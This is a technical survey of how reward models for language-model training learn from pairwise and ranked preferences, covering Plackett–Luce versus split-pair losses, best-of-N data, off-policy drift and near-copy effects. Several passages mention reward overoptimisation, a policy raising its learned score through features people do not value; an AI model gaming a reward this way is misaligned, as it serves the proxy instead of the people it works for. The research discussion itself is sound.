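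*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) proves that, under the Plackett–Luce model, a learner who sees only the winner of each set cannot achieve a faster rate with large sets than with pairs. Early proofs did not show the expected advantage of full rankings. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) point out in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that the existing guarantees, including the one from Zhu and colleagues, do not improve as rankings get longer and can even get worse.

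Fitted scores can be unsafe to optimise even with a more efficient loss. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible replies in which a policy that always chooses the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the reward model is trained on. They address this by lowering the scores of replies that are poorly represented in the data. The problem persists with rankings, because ranking the common replies more precisely provides little evidence about the rare ones.

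### Testing the two losses on robot tasks

The most direct recent test comes from robotics. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can read images, ranked three, four or five snapshots at a time by how close the arm was to completing the task in each. A small image network learned a reward from these rankings, and the arm learned from that reward.

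In each of 182 rounds, the rater ranked four randomly drawn sets. One version of the reward model used the Plackett–Luce loss, and another split each ranking into all its pairs. A third received four single pairs per round instead of four rankings. The researchers ran every version five times and measured how often the trained arm succeeded.

| Labels and loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
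| Rankings of 3, Plackett–Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett–Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Single pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| True reward, no rater | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Splitting the rankings did better than the Plackett–Luce loss in six of the nine matched comparisons. Averaged over all nine, the arm succeeded 54% of the time with split rankings and 52% with Plackett–Luce. On the button task with rankings of five, it succeeded 26% of the time with Plackett–Luce and 7% with split rankings. This was the only difference that was significant before correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.045), and it was not significant afterward (p = 0.405).

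Katkuri and colleagues cautiously read the button result as a sign that the joint loss can help with longer rankings. The experiment was very unlikely to detect the advantage that the theory predicts, because the predicted saving for sets of three to five is only a few per cent of the labels, while individual runs of the same method ranged from 0% to 100% success. This variation also makes it hard to interpret the strong result for single pairs, which averaged 55% success with far less information per round.

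In a smaller trial on the drawer task, the rater ranked only one set of three snapshots per round. The arm succeeded 49% of the time with Plackett–Luce and 55% with split rankings. The choice of snapshots made a much larger difference. In three runs with the Plackett–Luce loss, the arm succeeded 27% of the time when the snapshots were drawn at random and 93% when they were chosen from different stages of the task.

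According to a summary by Katkuri and colleagues, Lee and colleagues also compared the losses and proved that longer rankings can improve learning if their items are informative enough, but found that the pair loss ran faster and performed better in practice on the same rankings. Katkuri and colleagues also describe a theoretical argument for Plackett–Luce from Xu and Kankanhalli. When preferences are nearly certain, a small change in one probability can greatly change a model's other predictions, and Plackett–Luce is less sensitive to such changes than Bradley–Terry.

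### Training a policy directly from ranked choices

Rankings can also train a policy without a separate reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) takes the Bradley–Terry loss and replaces each score with

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\rho$ is its starting point. Making a reply more likely than it was at the start raises its score, so fitting the preferences changes the policy itself. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, make the same substitution in the losses for a single best pick and for a ranking of the top $k$ replies. The top-$k$ loss keeps the first $k$ factors of the Plackett–Luce product and drops the rest.

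Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, wrote five replies to each of about 64,000 prompts. Another company's reward model ranked the replies, so no person labelled the training data. An AI judge then compared the trained policy's answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 also reports a win rate adjusted for length, because judges tend to favour longer answers.

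The table includes another choice model, *Mallows-RMJ*, in which the probability of picking a reply depends on its place in the true order, not on how far apart the scores are.

| Training labels and loss | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard, first judge | Arena-Hard, second judge | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best against worst, DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% | 1.5 |
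| All pairs implied by the top two, DPO | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | – | 11.5 |
| Best of five, softmax | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 3.5 |
| Top two of five, Plackett–Luce | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 24.9% | 3.5 |
| Top two of five, Mallows-RMJ | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% | 3.5 |

Tang and Feng conclude that richer labels give better policies, but the softmax results only weakly support this. Learning from the best of five instead of a best–worst pair raised the AlpacaEval win rate by almost eight points, but adjusting for length removed nearly all of the gain. Adding the second rank changed little on any measure. With a different AI judge, the advantage over ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard disappeared for this model. On a second base model, Gemma-2-9B-it, Mallows-RMJ kept a small lead under that judge, 51.0% to 49.4%, but the margins of error overlapped.

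The choice model also explains much of the best result. Mallows-RMJ reached 48.7% on AlpacaEval when trained on only the best and worst replies, the same labels that ordinary DPO uses. It therefore achieved about two-thirds of its total gain over DPO without using rankings longer than a pair.

Splitting rankings into pairs probably did poorly because of how the pairs entered the training, so the result is not strong evidence against the method. A top-two ranking of five replies implies seven pairs, and training took nearly eight times as long as with one pair per prompt. This suggests that each pair was a separate training example, which made InstructGPT's reward model overfit. A fair test of the pair loss would treat the seven pairs from each ranking as one training example and average their losses.

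### Whether the lower ranks are too noisy

A rater may choose the best reply carefully and then rank the rest without much thought. Tang and Feng suggest this is why lengthening the rankings eventually stopped helping in their experiments. Zhu and colleagues cite research recommending that people compare no more than seven options at once, fewer than the nine replies that some InstructGPT raters had to rank.

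This objection is only partly right. If C and D are almost equally good, raters will often disagree about their order. This disagreement does no harm, because the Plackett–Luce model can represent it with two close scores, which give a probability near one half. The model goes wrong when raters are less careful about the bottom of the ranking than about the top, because it assumes the same amount of noise at every step.

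For example, suppose one reply is better than three others of equal quality, and raters put it first 70% of the time. Fitting the softmax loss to the first picks alone gives a gap of $\log 7$, or 1.95. Now suppose that raters fill in the remaining places at random, so that when the better reply misses first place, it is as likely to come last as second. Fitting the Plackett–Luce loss to these full rankings gives a gap of only 1.30 and a predicted 55% chance that the better reply comes first. Splitting the same rankings into pairs hardly helps, giving a gap of 1.39 and a predicted chance of 57%.

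Careless lower ranks would not change which reply best-of-N picks in this example, because the better reply still has the highest score. They would, however, weaken the reward for that reply in reinforcement learning and distort any cut-off that depends on the scale of the scores.

A simple remedy is to leave the later picks out of the product. With four equally good replies, the first pick provides 39% of the information in the full ranking, the second 35% and the third 26%. A trainer who distrusts the third pick can drop it and keep 74% of the information.

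The available measurements don't show that training on lower ranks does much harm. Tang and Feng trained with Mallows-RMJ on the top one, two, three and four of five replies, where the top four amount to a full ranking. The AlpacaEval win rates were 51.2%, 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard they were 36.3%, 37.2%, 37.7% and 37.4%. Two or three ranks may be slightly better than one or four, but chance could account for the differences. A reward model produced these rankings, so the test has little bearing on the careless rankings people may give when they get tired or lose interest after choosing a winner, which are a more plausible source of harm.

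Katkuri and colleagues also used an AI rater, and they instructed it to give a complete ranking "even if differences are subtle". Some of the lower ranks in their data were presumably guesses. In one of their pairwise baselines, the rater could answer that it was unsure or saw no meaningful difference, and they left those pairs out of training.

### Which loss developers use

The Bradley–Terry loss on pairs remains the standard. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward models trained on pairwise data, and the *Nemotron-Cascade* reward model of 2025 uses it. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook begins its chapter on reward models with Bradley–Terry training and lists a loss for larger sets of responses among the variants.

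The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents both the Plackett–Luce loss and splitting rankings into pairs as established ways to learn from ranked data. It adds that rankings carry more information than pairs but take more work to provide.

The preference for pairs is reasonable given the evidence. The joint loss has a small theoretical advantage when rankings follow its assumptions, but experiments have not shown a consistent practical advantage. The two losses also need similar amounts of compute, since both require only one score per reply if the trainer keeps each prompt's pairs together. The pair loss also works with incomplete rankings and ties without a new formula, because the trainer can include just the pairs the rater put in order.

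A different shortcut discards much more. Tang and Feng note that many academic studies score several replies to each prompt with a reward model and keep only the highest and lowest. In the blue-sky example, this would leave only the comparison between A and D, which the reward model already gets right with probability 0.88, and remove both correct-but-imperfect replies.

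## How the choice of candidates shapes the learned score

Keeping only the best and worst replies wastes labels and changes the scores the reward model learns. Two developers who use the same raters and policy can get different scores if they give the raters different replies to compare.

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out which scores a reward model learns when a developer samples N replies to a prompt and a rater picks the best. The best reply is paired with either a random one of the other N − 1 (a *best-against-random* pair) or the worst of the N (a *best-against-worst* pair). With N = 2, both are ordinary comparisons. They assume that no two replies are equally good and that the rater never makes a mistake.

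### What the pairs record

Let $P(A,B)$ be the probability that a pair in the data has A as the chosen reply and B as the rejected one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define the *conditional preference distribution* as

$$\omega(A \succ B) = \frac{P(A,B)}{P(A,B)+P(B,A)}.$$

Across pairs of replies A and B, training with the Bradley–Terry loss brings $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ as close as it can to how often A is the chosen reply when the two appear together.

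The fit can be exact if the chosen and rejected replies are independent of each other, given the prompt. Suppose the chosen reply comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected one from $p_-$. Then

$$\frac{P(A,B)}{P(B,A)} = \frac{p_+(A)\,p_-(B)}{p_+(B)\,p_-(A)} = \frac{p_+(A)/p_-(A)}{p_+(B)/p_-(B)}.$$

The Bradley–Terry odds are $e^{r_A}/e^{r_B}$, so the score of a reply $y$ has to be $\log\big(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\big)$, plus a constant for each prompt. If the data don't have the Bradley–Terry form, training finds the closest approximation. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, the predicted preferences were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the data had that form and by 6.6 points when they did not.

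### The score for N = 2 and N = 8

To get this independence, Pukdee and colleagues first study an idealised dataset in which the rejected reply is a fresh sample from the policy, not one of the original N. The target score is then

$$r(y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{best of }N}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} + c,$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the policy's own probability of writing $y$.

Let $F$ be the share of the policy's replies that are no better than $y$, and $F^-$ the share that are strictly worse. Reply $y$ is the best of N if all N samples are no better than $y$ but not all are strictly worse, which has probability $F^N - (F^-)^N$. Since $F - F^-$ is just $P_{\text{base}}(y)$, dividing by it gives

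$$\frac{P_{\text{best of }N}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} F^{\,N-1-j}\,(F^-)^{\,j}.$$

Both $F$ and $F^-$ are higher for a better reply, so their sum is too. The learned scores therefore rank the replies correctly, although nobody observed the true reward.

Any one wording is usually very improbable, so $F$ and $F^-$ are almost equal and the sum is close to $N F^{N-1}$. The score is then $(N-1)\log F$ plus a constant. For example, three replies to the blue-sky prompt might be at the 90th, 60th and 30th percentiles of what the policy writes.

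| Comparison | Gap, N = 2 | Predicted preference | Gap, N = 8 | Predicted preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90th against 60th | 0.41 | 60% | 2.84 | 94% |
| 60th against 30th | 0.69 | 67% | 4.85 | 99% |
| 90th against 30th | 1.10 | 75% | 7.69 | 99.95% |

The replies and the rater's opinions are the same in both cases, but every gap between scores is seven times as wide with N = 8. Unless the developer rescales the scores, this affects reinforcement learning in the same way as dividing the penalty $\beta$ by seven.

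The gaps between scores depend only on where the replies rank in the policy's output, not on how much better one reply is than another, and they are small near the top. With N = 2, the model gives a 99th-percentile reply only a 52% chance of beating a 90th-percentile one. If the rejected reply is instead the worst of a separate set of N, the score becomes $(N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$, and that chance rises to 92%.

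### Two replies from the same set

In practice, developers take both replies from the same N candidates. The chosen reply is then always the better one, so $\omega$ is 1 for every pair. The Bradley–Terry formula reaches 1 only when the gap between the two scores is infinite, so no finite scores fit these pairs best, as with a single pick. The size of the gaps after training depends on the network and on how long it trains.

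Pukdee and colleagues prove that, among reward models with a cap on their scores, the best fit to best-against-random pairs approaches the best fit to the idealised data as N grows. The difference shrinks in proportion to $1/(N-1)$, because a reply picked at random from many leftovers is almost a fresh sample. For best-against-worst pairs, the difference shrinks exponentially. But the constants in these results can be enormous. If scores may range from −5 to 5, the constant in the proof for best-against-random pairs is in the millions, so the proof gives no useful guarantee at any N a developer would use.

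The infinite gaps also come from assuming a perfect rater. Suppose instead that raters follow the softmax choice model and the four sky replies have scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. In any set that contains both A and D, the odds of picking A over D are $e^2$, and drawing the loser at random doesn't change them. A is therefore the chosen reply in 88% of the best-against-random pairs that contain both, as the original scores predict, and this holds for every N. Best-against-worst pairs exaggerate the difference. If the raters rank all four replies, A is the chosen reply in 97% of its pairs with D, because D is chosen over A only when D ranks first and A ranks last.

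The sevenfold widening applies mainly to labels from a consistent source, such as another reward model. Noisy human picks would widen the gaps less, or not at all.

### Wider margins, fewer links

In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues show that the number of pairs a reward model needs depends on two quantities. The *margin* is the gap between two replies' target scores. A wide margin is useful because the fitted gap can be quite wrong before the order flips. *Connectivity* measures how well the training pairs pin down the comparisons that matter later:

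$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two reward models the network could represent, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores $f$ gives the two replies in a pair. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, two reward models can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs, and training gives no way to choose between them.

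A larger N widens the quality gap within pairs but leaves fewer comparisons between middling replies. With N = 2, both replies come from the middle half of the policy's output in 25% of pairs. With N = 8, this falls to 6% for best-against-random pairs and 0.4% for best-against-worst pairs. As N grows further, nearly every best-against-random pair includes one of the policy's very best replies, and best-against-worst pairs keep comparing the top of its output with the bottom.

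Connectivity could fall exponentially with N, but the proofs don't show that it must, because part of the upper bound doesn't shrink as N grows. Measured connectivity fell with N on both synthetic data and real prompts.

The earlier paper also measured both quantities on four public preference datasets. Each supplied 10,000 pairs for training a reward model, and all the test pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset.

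| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the narrowest margins but beats the two safety-focused datasets, which fits the idea that connectivity matters. But four datasets are too few to establish this, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test data was similar to its own.

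Wide margins seem to conflict with advice from research on *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses which pairs to label. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the most informative pairs. Their method favours pairs where the current data leave the better reply uncertain, even if another pair's gap is estimated less precisely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label on a pair with a gap of 4 carries only 7% as much information about that gap as a label on an exact tie.

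Zhao and Jun take the true scores as fixed and ask where the next label is most useful. In the analysis of best-of-N data, by contrast, changing N changes the target scores themselves, so replies that would have been nearly tied end up further apart.

### Choosing N and the candidates

Pukdee and colleagues conclude from this trade-off that the developer should use a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful, putting the resources saved toward more pairs. They also conclude that the developer should choose candidates so that many fall between the replies the reward model will need to tell apart.

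They tested the rule about N on synthetic data with 16 items, using the idealised pairs. When there were few pairs, larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

The test on real prompts reproduced only half of this pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the replies, a stronger reward model labelled them, and the researchers trained a final layer on top of a frozen Llama network. Larger N again helped when there were few pairs, and best-against-worst pairs did better than best-against-random pairs. The differences shrank with more pairs, but N = 2 never outperformed larger N.

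One result from this test casts doubt on the advice to use a large N when human labels are scarce. Accuracy was the same with 2,048 pairs at N = 16 as with 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but N = 16 required twice as many replies. Pukdee and colleagues write that a knockout tournament finds the best of N in at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but this is the number of rounds. The tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 when N is 16. The 2,048 pairs would therefore take 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 at N = 2. A person choosing from a list might work faster, but would still have to read twice as much text. A large N saves labels only if a 16-way pick takes about as much work as a two-way one, and in that case the softmax loss could use all 16 replies instead of two.

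The rule about the pool follows from the formula for the score. If the developer doubles the probability of every reply between the 60th and 90th percentiles, the replies that were at those two percentiles move to the 46th and 92nd, and with N = 8 the gap between their scores grows from 2.84 to 4.85.

To test this, the researchers varied how common replies in a chosen quality band were, then trained on 512 best-against-random pairs with N = 4. On safety prompts, adding low-scoring replies helped most and adding high-scoring ones hurt substantially, as they had predicted. The important contrast on these prompts is between harmful and acceptable replies, with mediocre ones in between. On general prompts, making mid- and high-scoring replies less common helped.

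The result for school mathematics problems is harder to interpret. Removing some of the middling replies helped, but adding top-scoring ones hurt. Pukdee and colleagues point out that most of the policy's replies already scored close to the correct test answers and well above the wrong ones. This explanation is plausible, but a developer would need to know these distributions in advance to choose the right range of scores. The labelling reward model was also poor at recognising correct mathematics, so the researchers kept only test pairs in which it scored the correct answer at least 2 points higher than the wrong one.

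A more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. In experiments with DPO, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) compared training on the best and worst of six replies with training on two random replies from the same six. The random pairs produced better policies in several cases.

### When the policy leaves its old replies behind

The policy that writes the candidates changes during reinforcement learning, so the reward model has to score replies unlike those it trained on. Suppose many of the original replies about the sky contained factual errors, and raters mostly chose the ones without them. The reward model learns to detect errors. Once the policy stops making them, its replies differ in clarity or tone instead, and the reward model learned little about either from the original comparisons. The policy can then raise its score through features that people don't value.

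*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more comparisons of the old replies may not solve this. When a reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, training finds the scores that fit the old replies best among those the model can represent. Even with unlimited data, these are generally not the scores that would fit the new replies best.

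One method is meant to correct for changes in the policy without new labels. It weights each old comparison according to how much likelier its two replies are under the current policy than under the original one, then retrains the reward model with these weights. On a summarization task, this raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter policy against reference summaries from 63% to 74%, as judged by the larger reward model that had supplied the labels.

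Most of that gain may come from moving the anchor of the penalty, rather than from the weights. The method requires the policy to stay close to its most recent version instead of the original. In a single-run test, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights also varied very little, because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them stable. A pair a million times more likely under the new policy therefore counted at most 1.4% more.

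A reward model can be mismatched with the policy before reinforcement learning begins. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports policy training with 17 reward models. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and policy were built on different base models or trained on different prompts.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

The direct remedy is to label the current policy's replies, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019 by collecting labels while the policy trained. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives theoretical support for this. Its error bound includes a term for the mismatch, and that term shrinks when the compared replies are closer to the policy's own. The paper does not give a rule for how many labels to collect.

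*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF, using a fixed reward model in place of people. Overoptimisation, where a policy's score rises without the policy getting better, decreased in later rounds, but the decrease levelled off after about three rounds. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

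*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updated a reward model with comparisons between replies generated before and after a policy update. Policies did better when the reward model trained on a mixture of these comparisons and the earlier preference data than when it trained on either alone.

The evidence from DPO is mixed. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), five rounds of training on fresh pairs clearly beat five passes over the pairs from the first round. But the fresh version also had five times as many labelled pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freshness. *InCo-DPO* (2025), by contrast, found that a 7-billion-parameter policy improved more from pairs written by a much stronger 72-billion-parameter model than from its own. A policy trained with DPO can benefit from copying better answers,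 so this result gives little reason to think that training a separate reward model on the stronger model's pairs would make it judge the weaker policy's replies more accurately.

The largest reported gain comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which compares four ways of training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The offline version collected every comparison from the starting policy. The periodic version sampled new replies after every 25,600 comparisons and retrained from scratch. The online version updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The fourth version was also online, but chose which replies to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the result the offline version reached with 200,000.

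All three alternatives beat the offline version, but the tenfold saving came from the fourth version's combined changes. Even with fresh comparisons, online training eventually collapsed unless the researchers added a small positive constant to every training signal. They simulated the raters with a larger reward model, generating choices from the Bradley–Terry formula. They also used that model to evaluate the final policies, so the experiment could not reveal a policy that had learned to exploit the model's mistakes. The thousandfold saving at a million labels is an extrapolation.

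The fourth version samples sixteen replies, scores them with 100 small networks that share one large network, and selects the two replies for which the networks' predicted preferences vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, it selected "positive" and "Neutral." The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between those would have given the reward model almost no information.

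## Near-identical candidates and the independence assumption

Asking a rater to choose between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." only wastes a label. Putting both into a larger set with a substantively different reply can do more harm by making the reward model's scores wrong. The softmax assumes that the odds between two candidates do not depend on which others the rater sees. Economists call this assumption *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA).

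The assumption follows directly from the formula. Dividing the softmax probability of candidate $i$ by that of candidate $j$ gives

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \frac{e^{r_i}/\sum_k e^{r_k}}{e^{r_j}/\sum_k e^{r_k}} = e^{r_i - r_j}.$$

The sum over the whole set cancels, so adding or removing other candidates cannot change the ratio.

Suppose half of all raters prefer a response that explains why the sky is blue through a story about bouncing balls, and half prefer a plain explanation. Now suppose a third candidate response is a copy of the story with one adjective changed.

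| Reply | Two replies shown | Copy added, softmax prediction | Copy added, likely behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain explanation | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Story | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| Copy of the story | – | 33% | 25% |

Adding a second copy of the story gives raters who prefer the plain explanation no reason to switch. Raters who prefer the story split evenly between the copies, so the odds of the plain explanation against the original story rise from 1 to 2. A reward model fitted to these three-way picks would score the plain explanation $\log 2$, or 0.69, above the story and predict that the explanation wins 67% of direct comparisons, when the two are actually tied.

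Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, when the theory was new, using the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. Later writers retold it with a red bus and a blue bus. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history. The softmax gives each copy its own independent draw of noise, so more copies mean more chances to win.

### How the majority's favourite gets the lower score

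Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed in *RLHF and IIA* that this can reverse the order of the scores. Their main experiment used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer with just "no", while GPT-4 usually also mentioned Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project. The researchers sampled 100 replies from each model for training and validation and another 100 for testing.

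GPT-4 also simulated the raters. For each query, it was randomly instructed either to look for a concise answer (30% probability) or to choose as someone trying to learn more (70%). There were two training sets of 800 queries each. Every query had one concise reply, along with one informative reply in the first set and three in the second. In both sets, the simulated raters picked an informative reply about 70% of the time.

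The reward model, a small version of Google's PaLM 2 trained with the softmax loss, then predicted choices on 1,000 new pairs. After training on pairs, it was right about 70% of the time, which is roughly the highest accuracy a model can reach with these raters by always preferring one type of reply. It was right less than half the time after training on sets of four, and it tended to score the concise replies higher.

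The reversal takes only a few steps to reproduce. The three informative replies share 70% of the picks, or about 23% each, and the concise reply gets 30%. Since the informative replies are much alike, the network gives them nearly the same score. The loss is lowest when the predicted share of the concise reply is also 30%:

$$\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+3e^{i}} = 0.3, \qquad c - i = \log\frac{0.3}{0.7/3} = \log\frac{9}{7} \approx 0.25,$$

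where $c$ and $i$ are the scores of the concise and informative replies. IIA then carries this gap over to pairs, where the model predicts that the concise reply wins 56% of the time. Raters actually choose it 30% of the time. Training on pairs gives $c - i = \log(0.3/0.7)$, or −0.85, which has the right sign.

Converting each pick into several pairwise results, which Xu and colleagues suggest might be more robust, doesn't help in this case. A pick of the concise reply becomes three wins over informative ones, while a pick of an informative reply becomes one win over the concise reply and two over its own near-copies. The concise reply therefore wins an average of 0.9 comparisons with informative replies per query and loses 0.7, which gives the same gap of $\log(9/7)$. Full rankings do help. If the raters who prefer informative replies place all three above the concise one, splitting the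 rankings into pairs recovers the correct 70%. The Plackett–Luce loss also gets the order right, but it overstates the preference at 80%.

### How much depends on the simulated raters

If all candidates had equal scores, the softmax would predict picks in proportion to the number of candidates of each type. The fit therefore gives a type the lower score whenever raters pick it less often than its share of the candidates in mixed sets. In the Oppenheimer experiment, the informative type made up 75% of the candidates but was preferred by 70% of the raters, so it received the lower score. Had 80% preferred it, the fit would have ranked the two types correctly, but the gap between their scores would have shrunk from 1.39 to 0.29.

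The reversal also required raters to be nearly indifferent among the three informative replies. Under IIA, raters who choose the informative reply 70% of the time in a pair would choose one of three such replies 87.5% of the time. The simulated raters stayed at about 70%, but a share above 75% would have preserved the original order. The authors report similar results for other prompts but present only this one.

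In a more general version, the policy itself fills the sets with random samples. There are two types of rater and two types of reply, and each rater is indifferent among replies of the preferred type. Xu and colleagues prove that the scores come out reversed, given enough data, when the share of raters who prefer a type is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^{N}}{1-\zeta^{N}-(1-\zeta)^{N}},$$

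where $\zeta$ is the probability that the policy writes that type and $N \geq 3$ is the size of the set. This is again the type's average share of the places in mixed sets. For a policy that writes the majority's type 80% of the time, the threshold is 66% with sets of four and 76% with sets of eight. With pairs it is always 50%, so the majority's type never loses.

The simulation used a 60% majority and this 80% policy. After training on pairs, the policy wrote the majority's type almost exclusively, but after training on larger sets, it wrote the other type. This failure is troubling because it comes from a policy that is already good at producing what most people want. DPO fails under the same condition.

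Some methods fail even when raters compare only two replies at a time. *Inclusive learning*, which aims to match the diversity of people's preferences, uses a reply's log-probability as its score. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an idea that the policy can word in 10 ways, and 40% prefer one that it can word in 100 ways. If training omits the penalty for moving away from the starting model, each wording of the first idea becomes 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second, so the first idea gets only 13% of the total probability. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long replies, because these have more equivalent wordings.

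### A model in which appeals are correlated

The obvious fix is to let the noise be correlated across candidates. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies the *correlated probit* model, in which the appeals of all candidates follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The appeals of near-copies have a correlation close to 1, while those of replies that suit opposing tastes are negatively correlated. The rater still picks the candidate with the highest appeal.

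Pairs cannot reveal these correlations. In this model,

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(U_A-U_B)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A pair shows only the ratio of the gap to the spread. The theorem says that with three or more candidates, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce exactly the same pairwise probabilities. The case where all the means are equal makes this easy to see, because every pair then splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

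A choice among three can tell these cases apart. Let A and its near-copy A′ have correlation $\rho$, let B be independent of both, and let all three have the same mean and variance. B then wins with probability

$$\frac14 + \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

This is 33% when $\rho$ is 0, 38% at 0.5, 45% at 0.9 and 50% when the copies are identical. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine all the means and correlations, up to a shared shift and a choice of scale. They first recover the probability of each full order. For instance, the chance that a rater ranks $i$ above $j$ above $k$ is the chance that $j$ beats $k$ minus the chance that $j$ beats both. The six orders of three candidates correspond to six wedges of a plane, and the wedge probabilities determine the shape of the normal distribution. Triples that share a pair can then be combined to cover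 any number of candidates.

A best-of-three choice works because it records two comparisons by the same person. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a related result for pairs. Standard estimators cannot recover the amount of variation among raters from anonymous comparisons, but two labels known to come from the same person provide the missing information.

To estimate every mean and covariance of $n$ candidates to within $\varepsilon$, the method needs on the order of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ observations of three candidates each, ignoring logarithmic factors. A lower bound shows that no method can improve on this scaling, since every pair of candidates has to appear together about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The guarantee also contains a factor of $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest order of any three candidates. Even in the best case, with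 all six orders equally likely, that factor exceeds $10^{18}$, so the theorem gives growth rates but no usable sample size. A sampled reply also typically appears in only one set, so a practical version would have to predict correlations from the text.

The experiments used synthetic data, sushi rankings, and ratings of jokes and films, but no language-model replies. Each model received a person's ranking of four items and had to predict that person's choice between two others. On synthetic data with equal means and strong correlations, the probit trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while the softmax model and a probit trained on pairs were at chance. On real data the advantage almost disappeared. The best-of-three probit and the softmax model had the same median accuracy, to the nearest percentage point, in 14 of 16 comparisons. In the other two, the best-of-three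 probit was two points better on one sushi dataset and one point worse on one set of film ratings. The probit trained on pairs was worse than the softmax model in all 16 comparisons.

Modeling correlations did change which items belonged together. Under the softmax model, the best two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to the same people. The best menu under the best-of-three probit paired tuna with sea urchin, which some people love and others avoid. A system that shows users several replies could also benefit from modeling correlations, while one that returns a single reply mostly needs accurate mean utilities.

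### Near-copies in pairwise data

Pairs avoid the reversal in the Oppenheimer experiment, but copies can still affect a reward model. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard regularised Bradley–Terry fit can change substantially when the data gain a near-copy of an existing reply. The fit ranks replies by their average win rate against everything else in the data. Adding copies of one reply gives it more weight in the other replies' averages, which can change their ranking if raters differ.

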